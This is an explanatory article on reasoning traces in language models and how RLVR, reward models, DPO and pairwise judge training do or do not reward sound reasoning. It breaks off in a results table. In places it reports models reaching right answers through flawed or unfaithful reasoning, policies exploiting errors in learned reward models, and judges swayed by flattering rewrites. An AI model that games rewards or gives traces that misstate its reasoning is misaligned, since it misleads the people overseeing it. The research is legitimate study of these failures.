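# Training language models to tell sound from flawed reasoning by comparing pairs of reasoning traces

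## Why does a correct answer not show that the reasoning was sound?

A language model usually writes out its working on a mathematics problem before it gives an answer. The working and the answer together are a reasoning trace, which many researchers call a "chain of thought". A trace is sound if its steps justify its conclusion and flawed if they do not. One way to teach a model the difference is to show it two traces for the same problem and train it to pick the one that deserves more trust. One reason to do this is that the usual way of training models to reason checks only the final answer.

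The usual training often has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it to reproduce chosen examples, such as worked solutions, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model, now called the policy, produces its own traces instead of reproducing examples. An automatic process scores these traces, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each trace the policy samples for a problem is called a rollout.

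In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer, and the score comes directly from that check. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and the Tulu 3 project (2024), and describes the reward as binary, based only on whether the output is correct under fixed rules.

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), now a common algorithm for RLVR. For each problem GRPO samples a group of rollouts, 64 of them in the original experiments, and rates each one against the others. The rating is the rollout's advantage:

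A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, so a bad step in a trace that reaches a correct answer is reinforced as much as the good steps around it.

### One fraction, four traces

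Suppose we have four reasoning traces for simplifying 16/64. Trace A divides the top and bottom by 16 and gets 1/4. Trace B crosses out the 6 in both numbers and is left with 1/4. Trace C uses the same method as A but miscalculates 64 ÷ 16 as 5 and gets 1/5. Trace D is a guess of 1/2 with no working.

| Trace | Working | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | divides top and bottom by 16 | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
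| B | crosses out the sixes | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| C | divides by 16, with a slip | 1/5 | 0 | −1 |
| D | guesses | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 1/2, which gives the advantages in the last column. B gets the same advantage as A, although crossing out digits is not a valid way to simplify fractions. The same method would wrongly turn 13/34 into 1/4. Apart from trivial cases like 20/30, it works for only three other fractions below one with two-digit numerators and denominators (19/95, 26/65 and 49/98). C is also flawed, since its last step is false, but its method would simplify any fraction if the arithmetic were right. It gets the same negative advantage as a bare guess.

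How much a trace gains or loses depends on the rest of its group. If D had also reached 1/4, the three right answers would have gained about 0.58 each and C would have lost 1.73. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias in GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that nearly all rollouts get right or nearly all get wrong. If all four had reached 1/4, every reward would have equalled the mean and the group would have contributed nothing to training. Training does not favour A over B in any of these cases.

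### How common is trace B?

Right answers reached by unsound reasoning are fairly common, at least in models of a few billion parameters. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, describe six kinds and use this same fraction to illustrate one of them. They studied a version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, after training on answer checks alone. Twenty-two of its solutions to mathematics problems reached the right answer by numerical coincidence, as trace B does. In 34, the largest category, the model applied an operation without checking its preconditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. In another 21, it wrote confused or invalid steps and then abruptly gave the correct result.

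Mang and colleagues call these last cases miracle steps. To investigate their cause, they made the model answer without any working. The right answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the miracle-step problems, against 63% of the problems it had solved through other kinds of unsound reasoning. They suspect that the model had memorized some answers before this training began. The experiment shows only that the right answer was often among the model's top candidates without any working, but that is enough to explain how a flawed derivation can end in a correct answer.

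Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *FAPO* that 20 to 40% of rollouts with correct answers contained flawed reasoning, across three models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The exact figure is uncertain because the judge was another language model, Qwen3-32B. Many of the judges they tested marked solutions down for minor issues such as an unsimplified fraction.

What happened to the rate during training seems to me harder to explain away.

 

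During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct rollouts that contained flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. The flawed traces helped early on by providing shortcuts to answers that the model could not yet derive properly. Later they seem to have limited its improvement. In a trial run that treated correct answers with flawed reasoning as failures, scores on a competition test rose more slowly at first but ended higher.

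*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that, on problems RLVR fails to teach, the quality of reasoning in rollouts with correct answers did not improve effectively during training, as scored by GPT-5-mini. On problems that combine text with images, reasoning can get worse during training. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found that under answer-only rewards, the rate at which a model's reasoning was inconsistent with its own answer rose from 6% at training step 60 to 19% at step 140.

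### Does the answer depend on the trace at all?

A model may also write a trace without using it to reach its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested for this with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

Causal importance is the degree to which the answer depends on the trace. It is measured by cutting the trace off after its first k tokens, forcing the model to answer at once, and recording the probability of its original answer. The score is the average difference, over every k, between this probability and the one after the complete trace. The difference is measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the trace never changes the probability of the answer 1/4, the score is 0.

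Sufficiency is how well the trace stands on its own. A second model, the verifier (here OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini), receives the trace with its answer removed, once with the question and once without. If the verifier reaches the same answer both times, the trace scores 1; otherwise it scores 0. Yu and colleagues call this test permissive because a trace can pass with necessary steps missing.

Neither measure tests soundness. Trace B could score well on both, because the model's answer may really depend on crossing out the sixes, and a verifier that follows the instruction "cross out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64" will get to 1/4 without the question. Low scores are informative, however. If causal importance is near zero, for example, the trace is poor evidence of how the model reached its answer, even if the steps look good.

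The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B and 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles and exercises that includes small sudokus, matrix manipulation and geometry. For each task, Yu and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on 20,000 examples, with eight rollouts per problem. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both measures reliably rose only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

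Across tasks, gains in accuracy had no significant correlation with gains in causal importance (0.17) and a clear one with gains in sufficiency (0.57). That contrast does not hold at other model sizes:

| Model | Accuracy and causal importance | Accuracy and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.59 (p = 0.0003) | 0.45 (p = 0.01) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.17 (p = 0.31) | 0.57 (p = 0.0001) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 (p = 0.26) | 0.17 (p = 0.39) |

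So the correlations are a weak basis for any general rule. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Yu and colleagues trained the 3B model again on the same tasks with the same settings, but prompted it to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning version had ended with low scores on both measures (below 0.15), the version without reasoning was slightly more accurate at the end of training, by 0.053 on average. On tasks where at least one score had ended high, the reasoning version was more accurate by 0.18. On the low-scoring tasks, reinforcement learning had improved the answers, and the traces had contributed little to the improvement. The most extreme case came from another model, Llama 3.2-3B. After training on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, its entire trace was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt.

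Results were better on competition-style mathematics. On the hardest level of MATH, a standard set of problems, the same training raised accuracy from 0.11 to 0.56, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The model's ability before reinforcement learning evidently matters a good deal too. On eight of the ReasoningGym tasks where both measures had been close to zero, causal importance ended near 0.4 and sufficiency near 0.65 when the model first had SFT on 64 worked solutions from a stronger model, compared with below 0.1 for both without it.

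### What an answer check reinforces

Checking only answers can still favour sound reasoning on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for GRPO when the group is large and sound traces reach the right answer more often than flawed ones. The four traces above fit the theorem's prediction, since A, the only sound one, has an advantage of +1, while B, C and D average −1/3.

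But B still gains. Training discourages flawed reasoning only through the flawed traces that miss the answer, so the effect the theorem describes depends on there being enough of them. Wen and colleagues expect the gap in success between sound and flawed traces to widen during training. It would narrow instead if training removed traces like C and D and left those like B.

They counted a success only when both the answer and the reasoning were right, with an 8-billion-parameter model as judge. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model did better after RLVR than before it, whether it had one attempt at a problem or 1,024. This is compatible with Ding and colleagues' finding that the share of correct traces with flawed reasoning stayed flat at 30%. For example, if accuracy rose from 40% to 70% while that share stayed the same, correct answers with sound reasoning would rise from 28% to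 49% of all rollouts, and correct answers with flawed reasoning would rise from 12% to 21%.

Averages over whole traces do not settle what happens to a single step. For that, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, derive an exact result in a simplified setting. At each step the model picks one skill from a fixed list, and the verifier checks only the final output. For any skill at any step, they define the task-advantage ratio:

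ρ = P(success if the model picks the skill) / P(success if it does not)

The expected update is proportional to 1 − 1/ρ, so training reinforces a step when ρ is above 1 and suppresses it when ρ is below 1. The step's validity affects the update only through its effect on the chance of final success.

On 16/64 alone, this favours the wrong step. Suppose a model always either divides the top and bottom by 16, getting the arithmetic right 80% of the time, or crosses out the sixes, which never fails. The ratio of the success rate with a step to the success rate without it is then 1.25 for crossing out and 0.8 for dividing, so training pushes the model towards crossing out. On a varied set of fractions, crossing out digits would nearly always fail, so the ratios would favour dividing.

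On this theory, checking the final answer is enough for training to find the correct chain when the correct step at every position raises the chance of success by some fixed margin and every wrong step lowers it. This condition must hold for the starting model and for any policy at least as likely to take the correct steps. The number of training iterations needed then grows with the square of the chain's length, which is manageable. Barzilai and colleagues think that most reasoning problems given to language models meet this condition, since a wrong step usually lowers the chance of success.

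In the parity counterexample, the model must work out which bits in a string to add up, then say whether the total is odd or even. If it picks the wrong bits, it still gives the right answer half the time. For a model that starts by choosing bits at random, the share of right answers that come from the right selection roughly halves with each bit added to the string, and at 20 bits it is about two in a million.

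Training can also fail on an easy problem if the starting model is poor. In another of their constructions, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. Writing 1 and 1 always passes the check, while writing 2 and 2 passes only if the prompt was 1. Let p be the model's initial chance of writing 1 at each step. If the first digit it writes is 1, it succeeds with probability p; if the first digit is 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Starting with 1 is therefore the better choice only when p is above 1/3. Training reaches a success rate of 100% from any start above that threshold, but from below it the model learns to write 2 and 2, and its success rate stays at 50%.

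The threshold is specific to the theoretical construction, so we should not expect to find the same number in a real model. The theory also assumes that training leaves the skills unchanged and learns only from successful rollouts, whereas GRPO also makes failed rollouts less likely. Still, the theory offers a plausible reason why 64 worked solutions made such a difference to Yu and colleagues' results. The solutions may have moved the model to a starting point from which correct steps made success more likely.

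## How does a comparison of two traces become a training signal?

A reader who sees traces A and B side by side can say that A is better, even though an answer check cannot distinguish them.

To learn from that verdict, a model needs a loss, a number that training is meant to reduce. Developers can train a separate model to score traces, train the policy to write the verdict itself, or make the policy more likely to write the preferred trace. The losses for these three methods look similar, but the resulting models do different things.

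### Scoring traces with a reward model

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns the scores of two items into the probability that one is preferred to the other. If trace A has score r_A and trace B has score r_B, then:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The scores come from a reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a number. As Feng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling*, set out, the reward model learns by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the preference in the data. When A is the preferred trace:

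loss = −log σ(r_A − r_B)

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the probability of preferring A is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training also corrects the model more strongly on pairs it gets wrong, because the size of the gradient with respect to the score difference is proportional to one minus the probability, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

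The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 give the same probability, the same loss and the same gradient with respect to the scores as 1.2 and 0.2. If every comparison is between two traces for the same problem, the loss doesn't put scores for different problems on a common scale. Two flawed traces for a hard problem could score 11.2 and 10.2 while two sound traces for an easy one score 1.2 and 0.2.

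An unknown constant added to every score does no harm when the scores only have to rank rollouts for one problem, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and the constant cancels. It is a serious problem when the scores are used to decide whether a single trace is good enough to trust, or whether the model should decline to answer.

Even when the reward model reasons in words, a comparison constrains only the ratio of the two scores, not their absolute values. In Feng and colleagues' method, the model first writes a critique of each response. It is then asked a question such as "Is this response good?", and the probability it gives to "Yes" is the score. The probability of preferring response A to response B is A's score divided by the sum of the two scores. Scores of 0.6 and 0.3 make that probability 2/3, but so do 0.06 and 0.03, even though a 6% chance of "Yes" would ordinarily mean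 that the response is bad.

This kind of training produces a separate model, which developers can use to score rollouts during reinforcement learning or to choose the best of several finished traces. The policy has not changed at this point.

### Training the policy to write the verdict

A generative pairwise judge reads both traces together and writes its verdict as text. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train the policy to be such a judge, a method they call Cognitive Pairwise Training (CPT). CPT comes before the policy's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions and its reinforcement learning.

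The input for each example is u = (x, a\*, τ_A, τ_B), where x is the problem, a\* is the reference answer (the known correct one), and τ_A and τ_B are the two traces. The target text v is a short analysis that ends in one of four labels:

- A is better
- B is better
- both are equally good
- both are equally bad

A much larger model, the teacher, wrote the analyses and labels. Li and colleagues kept only pairs on which most of its repeated verdicts agreed. The loss is the one used in ordinary SFT, averaged over the examples:

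loss = −log p_θ(v | u)

Here p_θ(v | u) is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to the target text after reading the input. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.73, the label contributes 0.31 to the loss, as it would under Bradley-Terry. But the target also includes the analysis that comes before the label. If the analysis took 295 tokens and the label 5, the label would make up less than 2% of the text the model learns to write. Li and colleagues want the model to learn the reasons for a verdict as well, such as how severe an error is and whether the answer follows from the working.

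The loss covers only the target, so the model learns to write a criticism of trace B without learning to reproduce either trace. Including B in the input therefore does not train the model to cross out digits.

The judge has the reference answer throughout this training, but the policy later gets only the problem it has to solve. The reference answer alone settles many comparisons. If it is 1/4, the judge can rank trace A above trace C by checking only their final answers. A policy checking its own work on a new problem can't use that shortcut because it has no reference answer. The judge needs something other than the final answers only when both are right, as with A and B, or both are wrong, as with C and D.

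"Better" is also broader than "sound". The prompt's criteria are correctness, logical soundness, clarity and efficiency, so the teacher may prefer the shorter of two sound traces.

CPT updates the policy's own parameters rather than producing a separate scoring model, so later training can either build on what the policy learned from the comparisons or erase it.

### Making the preferred trace more likely

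Direct preference optimization (DPO) also trains the policy itself, but it never asks for a verdict. It places each trace after the problem, as if the policy had written it, and measures how probable the policy finds the text. With A as the preferred trace, the loss that Li and colleagues use for their DPO baseline is:

loss = −log σ(β[(log π(A) − log π(B)) − (log π_ref(A) − log π_ref(B))])

π(A) is the probability that the policy gives to the whole of trace A. π_ref(A) is the probability from a frozen copy of the policy, taken before DPO began. The constant β controls how strongly a change in probability counts, and Li and colleagues set it to 0.1.

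When training starts, the policy and its copy are identical, so the quantity in square brackets is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of A by 6 and lowers that of B by 4, the bracket becomes 10, β times the bracket is 1, and the loss falls to 0.31. DPO is therefore a Bradley-Terry model in which a trace's score is β times the change in its log-probability since training began.

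This loss also depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability. If the log-probability of A fell by 5 and that of B by 15, the bracket would still be 10 and the loss still 0.31, although the policy would now be less likely to write either trace.

DPO and judge training teach different skills. DPO trains the policy to favour A's text over B's, but not to say what is wrong with B. A policy trained this way might stop crossing out digits and still miss the mistake in someone else's trace. Conversely, a model trained with CPT could learn to criticize the mistake and keep making it. Experiments therefore have to establish whether learning to judge helps a model solve problems.

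### What the "equal" labels add

DPO needs a preferred trace and a rejected one, so it cannot use a pair that the teacher labels equally good or equally bad. The basic Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for ties either. In CPT, these labels indicate whether the traces are acceptable, which a preference between them does not.

Li and colleagues formalize this by supposing that the model has an internal score d for any single trace. They add a threshold t, the lowest acceptable score, and a margin γ, the smallest gap that counts as a real difference. For any two traces A and B, the labels then follow a rule:

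- A is better if d_A ≥ d_B + γ, and B is better if d_B ≥ d_A + γ.
- The traces are equally good if their scores differ by less than γ and both are at least t.
- They are equally bad if their scores differ by less than γ and both are below t.

With a threshold of 1 and a margin of 0.5, the rule works like this:

| d_A | d_B | Label | Acceptable traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | A is better | A only |
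| 2.2 | 1.4 | A is better | both |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | A is better | neither |
| 1.6 | 1.3 | equally good | both |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | equally bad | neither |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | none | A only |

Adding 10 to every score would leave the first three labels unchanged. But it would turn 0.4 and 0.2 into 10.4 and 10.2, and the pair would then count as equally good under the rule, which contradicts the teacher's label. The model therefore can no longer shift its scores freely. If it also shifted the threshold by 10, every trace would stay on the same side of the threshold, so the same traces would be accepted and rejected.

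Li and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that if the labels follow this rule, the single test "is d at least t?" accepts both traces in an equally good pair and rejects both in an equally bad one. When one trace is better and the two fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the test accepts the better trace and rejects the other. This follows directly from the definitions, and it means that a model trained only on pairs could in principle judge one trace by itself.

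None of the four labels fits the last row of the table, because its scores of 1.2 and 0.9 are too close for a preference but fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The teacher still has to choose a label. Pairs like this are the most informative about exactly where the threshold lies, but the theory does not specify what the model learns from them.

The model also has to learn the threshold from a small part of the data. The first three rows have the same label even though the number of acceptable traces differs, so the threshold can't be inferred from a preference alone. In the main CPT training set, 8.5% of the labels are "equally bad" and 3.8% are "equally good". The set's 70,352 examples come from about 10,000 pairs, with roughly seven teacher outputs for each. If the outputs are spread evenly, only about 380 distinct pairs are labeled "equally good".

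A larger uncertainty is whether the internal score exists. Proposition 1 assumes that it does and shows that the four labels are compatible with it. A model might instead learn to spot differences between two traces without scoring either one on its own.

The rule has a testable consequence. If A beats B by at least γ and B beats C by at least γ, then A must beat C. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested two Llama 3 models as judges of chat responses and found violations of this pattern in 10.8% of samples for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.6% for the 70-billion one. Neither model had gone through CPT, so this is a reason to test the assumption on CPT models rather than evidence that it fails for them.

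### Is comparing easier than scoring?

Li and colleagues chose comparisons partly because they consider them easier and more stable than absolute scores, and less prone to bias towards long or polished text. They argue that a judge comparing traces does not have to keep one scale consistent across every problem, and that an unsupported step is easier to notice next to a trace that justifies the same step.

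Both arguments are plausible. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that absolute scores can be inconsistent between raters and can miss subtle differences. People also agree fairly well when they compare traces. In a check of 100 pairs by Li and colleagues, three annotators with training in computer science all chose the same label, out of four, for 70 pairs. But the annotators did not score the traces one at a time, so we can't tell from this check whether comparing was more stable than scoring.

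Repeated trials suggest that comparisons can be noisy. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same pair of responses 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. The median rate across tasks was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight tasks. The judges also scored each response separately on a ten-point scale, and the average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

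That contrast is less damaging to comparisons than it looks. Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality, and an average of 50 scores will be steadier than a single verdict. The scores were also bunched near the top of the scale, at about 9.3 and 9.4. Scores can be stable without separating sound traces from flawed ones, as they would be if a judge gave every response a 9.

Noise is also the easier problem to fix. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote over 11 verdicts was enough, on average, to match the 50-trial result with 95% probability. Li and colleagues take eight verdicts from the teacher and keep a pair only if at least five agree, which should remove many of the unstable pairs.

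Voting cannot remove a bias that pushes every verdict the same way, and the evidence against comparisons is stronger for this kind of bias. Tripathi and colleagues first recorded which of two chat responses a judge preferred. They then instructed another model to make the losing response sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts. Across four open judges of 3 to 72 billion parameters, the preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the responses and in 9% when it scored them separately.

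Absolute scoring, which rates each response separately, was also less easily misled by an assertive tone. In another test, one response followed all its formatting instructions and the other broke one to three of them. When the worse response was made more assertive, comparisons identified the better one much less often, especially if the worse one had broken only one or two instructions. Absolute scoring remained about as accurate as before.

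Comparing also made these judges less likely to call a tie. When two responses were designed to be equal in quality, the judges called a tie in 2 to 7% of cases, whereas separate scoring gave identical scores in 85 to 93%. This matters for CPT because its threshold depends on the "equal" labels. The CPT teacher seems less prone to this problem. It used those labels for 40 of the 100 pairs in the human check, compared with 41 to 53 for the annotators. When it disagreed with them, it tended to pick the more concise of two correct traces or the less wrong of two failures, so those pairs provided a preference instead of information about the threshold.

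The order of the traces can also affect the teacher's preference. Li and colleagues put the two traces in random order, so an unbiased teacher should prefer the first and the second about equally often. In a sample of 10,000 training pairs, the teacher came close to this, preferring the first in 43.7% of pairs and the second in 46.2%. In a later test, the same teacher compared only pairs in which both traces were right or both were wrong, and Li and colleagues had to correct for a bias of 22 percentage points towards the second. I suspect that order has the most influence when the final answers don't show which trace is better, which is also when the teacher most needs to read the reasoning.

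The evidence from chat responses does not carry over directly to mathematics, where a judge with a reference answer can rely on more than tone. Feng and colleagues tested mathematical solutions, but without giving the judge a reference answer. They compared two models trained on the same preference pairs: a Bradley-Terry reward model, which reads one response at a time, and GRAM, which reads both and picks one without writing any reasoning. GRAM sometimes did better on helpfulness and harmlessness, but it was consistently worse on mathematics and instruction following. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because paired inputs are rarer in pretraining text and because assessing two responses together is harder than assessing one.

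Pairwise judges did poorly even when they wrote out their reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to pick the better of two solutions was right on 53.7% of the mathematics pairs, barely better than guessing. Feng and colleagues' own method, which critiques and scores each solution separately, reached 85.4% with the same starting model. Reading two solutions at once cannot fully explain the poor results, because judges trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to score solutions separately also did worse than the plain Bradley-Terry model.

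The successful models in that experiment still learned from comparisons, but they did not have to read both solutions together. CPT does require this, but it also gives the model a reference answer and a teacher's written analysis to imitate. The judges that Feng and colleagues trained had neither. The case for CPT therefore needs evidence that this form of training improves the policy, and cannot rest on a general claim that comparing is easier.

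## How does this differ from outcome and step-level reward models?

Before CPT, researchers mostly taught models to recognize flawed solutions by scoring one trace at a time. An outcome reward model gives the whole trace a single score and is trained on whether final answers were right. A step-level reward model, also called a process reward model, scores every step. The two kinds are trained on different labels, so a model would learn different things from each about the fraction 16/64.

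### Labels from final answers

At OpenAI, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained an early outcome reward model. They introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems, and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a fine-tuned GPT-3 model. Each solution got the label y = 1 if its final answer was right and y = 0 if it was wrong. A second model then learned to predict this label after every token. If v_t is its prediction after token t, the loss at that token is:

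loss_t = (v_t − y)²

The target is the same at every token, so the labels do not show where a solution went wrong. At test time, the reward model scored 100 new solutions to a problem and returned the highest-scoring one. With this selection step, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

Cross-entropy loss worked about equally well for Cobbe and colleagues, and it later became the usual choice. For a trace with score r between 0 and 1:

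loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

Trace B, which crosses out the sixes, ends in 1/4, so its label is 1. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives 2.30. Training therefore pushes B's score up exactly as it does A's.

An outcome model could still learn to score B below A. Crossing out digits gives the wrong answer for nearly every other fraction, so a model trained on enough examples may give that step a low score wherever it appears. In one of five hand-picked examples from Cobbe and colleagues, the reward model gave a low score to a solution with a right answer but a faulty explanation. But they also found that a reward model much smaller than the model writing the solutions worked well, which they took as a sign that it may often rely on fairly coarse heuristics instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

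### Labels for each step

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to label individual steps as positive, negative or neutral. The labelers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, and for most of the data they stopped at the first mistake. The resulting training set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The reward model learns to predict the label after each step. With only two labels, good (1) and bad (0), the loss is the cross-entropy formula summed over the steps:

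loss = −Σ_i [y_i log r_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − r_i)]

Here y_i is the label of step i and r_i is its score. A careful labeler would reject B's first step, so y_1 = 0. A score of 0.9 for that step gives a loss of 2.30, and a score of 0.1 gives 0.11. With the outcome label, the higher score gives the lower loss.

Ranking whole traces requires a rule for combining the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply them to estimate the probability that every step is correct. Using the lowest step score instead made little difference. When the reward model chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of problems using the product and 77.6% using the minimum.

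Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, estimated them by sampling. For each step, another model (the completer) writes eight continuations from that point. The step's "hard" label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the known answer, and its "soft" label is the fraction that do. They trained their reward model on hard labels and scored each solution by its lowest step score.

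By this definition, a step is good if it can lead to the right answer, even if the step is invalid. Once trace B has crossed out the sixes, only 1/4 remains, so nearly every continuation will end there and both labels will be close to 1. Suppose the completer, starting from A's first step, gets the division right 80% of the time. The soft label for this valid step is then about 0.8, lower than the label for crossing out digits, while the hard labels for the two steps would be the same.

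Sampling can also hide C's mistake. If each of the eight continuations has a 10% chance of correcting the claim that 64 ÷ 16 is 5, there is a 57% chance that at least one will do so. The false step would then get the label "good".

### Scoring the three traces

Suppose each trace has two steps, one that chooses an operation and one that carries it out. The labels follow from the rules above. The step scores are made up to show what a model trained on human labels might produce.

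| Trace | Answer label | Human step labels | Hard sampled labels | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | good, good | good, good | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| B | right | bad, unlabeled | good, good | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| C | wrong | good, bad | good, depends on the samples | 0.95, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Neither answer labels nor sampled step labels can distinguish trace A from trace B. Human step labels can distinguish them, and they identify errors in B's method and C's arithmetic. A pairwise judge should rank A above both B and C.

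The teacher's verdict on B versus C is harder to predict. The criteria in CPT's prompt include both correctness and logical soundness, so a teacher could justify choosing B for its answer, choosing C for its method, or calling them equally bad. The combined step scores for B and C are almost identical, but the individual step scores still show which part of each trace to fix.

A comparison label ranks whole traces but doesn't show where the error is. In CPT, the teacher's written analysis can identify the faulty step, so the policy may still learn to locate errors. However, the majority vote that filters the teacher's output checks only the final label. A teacher could choose A over B for a poor reason, such as tidier notation, and the example would still pass the filter.

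### What the labels cost and require

Outcome labels take almost no computing once the answers are known. Sampled step labels take much more, since a five-step solution needs 40 continuations, and Wang and colleagues trained on about 440,000 solutions. CPT also takes a lot of computing. Its teacher, a model with 235 billion parameters, gave eight verdicts on each of about 91,000 candidate pairs, or roughly 728,000 verdicts in total. That is close to the number of human labels in PRM800K.

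Outcome labels and sampled step labels both depend on a known answer. A person can in principle judge a step without knowing the answer, and Lightman and colleagues expect this to matter in fields where answers are hard to check. They still gave their labelers the answers, because knowing the answer can help people notice their own misunderstandings.

CPT also differs in what the trained model reads. Both kinds of reward model learn to score a trace from the problem and the trace alone, although their labels may depend on the answer. CPT's judge also sees the reference answer, so the reward models' training task is closer to a policy checking its own work.

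In a long trace, a model may make a mistake, notice it and go back. A mistake that the model later corrects doesn't affect the outcome label. But a step-level model trained to spot the first error may give the mistaken step a low score, and under either combining rule the whole trace then scores low. Under the labeling rules in *VersaPRM* (2025), a step that corrects an earlier mistake can count as good, but the mistaken step is still bad, so the minimum stays low.

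Sampled labels are less strict, since a mistaken step can be labeled good if the completer recovers from it. Trace B passes because of the same leniency. Multiplying step scores also penalizes longer traces. Ten steps that each score 0.99 give a product of 0.90, while a hundred give 0.37.

A pairwise judge reads each trace to the end, so it can give credit for correcting an earlier mistake. It may also choose a shorter trace that needed no correction, because efficiency is one of CPT's criteria. There is little evidence on how well any of these methods handles very long traces. Cobbe and colleagues limited solutions to 400 tokens and Wang and colleagues to 512, while CPT limited the traces it compared to 2,000 or 4,000 tokens, depending on difficulty.

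### Judging during reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, a reward model can score the policy's rollouts. Wang and colleagues did this with PPO (proximal policy optimization), giving a reward at the end of each reasoning step. If the step scores are accurate, the policy gets a low reward every time it crosses out digits.

CPT's discriminator is part of the policy and never gives a reward. The later reinforcement learning uses an ordinary answer check. Li and colleagues give 1.0 for a correct answer and another 0.2 for putting the final answer in a valid format. If all three traces are properly formatted, A and B each receive 1.2 and C receives 0.2. Even if the policy learned from CPT exactly what is wrong with B, it would still get the full reward for writing it.

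CPT can therefore affect reinforcement learning only through the policy itself. If learning to judge makes the policy less likely to cross out digits, there will be fewer traces like B to reinforce. The reward does nothing to maintain the ability to judge, but it also gives the policy no incentive to mislead a judge.

That incentive is a serious concern with learned reward models. Even selecting among finished solutions can expose their flaws. Cobbe and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to select from a set of solutions, and found that accuracy rose as the set grew to 400, then fell with larger sets. They attribute the fall to larger searches eventually turning up wrong solutions that happen to score highly.

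Step-level models can be more resistant to this. On the easiest fifth of problems in Lightman and colleagues' test, the outcome model's results worsened slightly with more samples, while the step-level model's did not. But the step-level model still missed subtle errors, such as one in a solution that counted five ways to exchange colored balls when there were ten.

Reinforcement learning is a tougher test of a reward model than selection is, because the policy can learn to produce whatever scores well. *VeriGate* (2026) acknowledges that step-level models improve credit assignment, which matches rewards to the steps that earned them. But it considers them problematic as the main source of reward, because a policy can exploit their systematic errors without reasoning any better.

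### Do step-level models help in practice?

The early results were encouraging. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, step-level rewards beat a learned outcome reward for both of the models they trained. These are the accuracies on GSM8K and on the harder MATH problems:

| Policy and test | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward model | Step-level reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
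| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |
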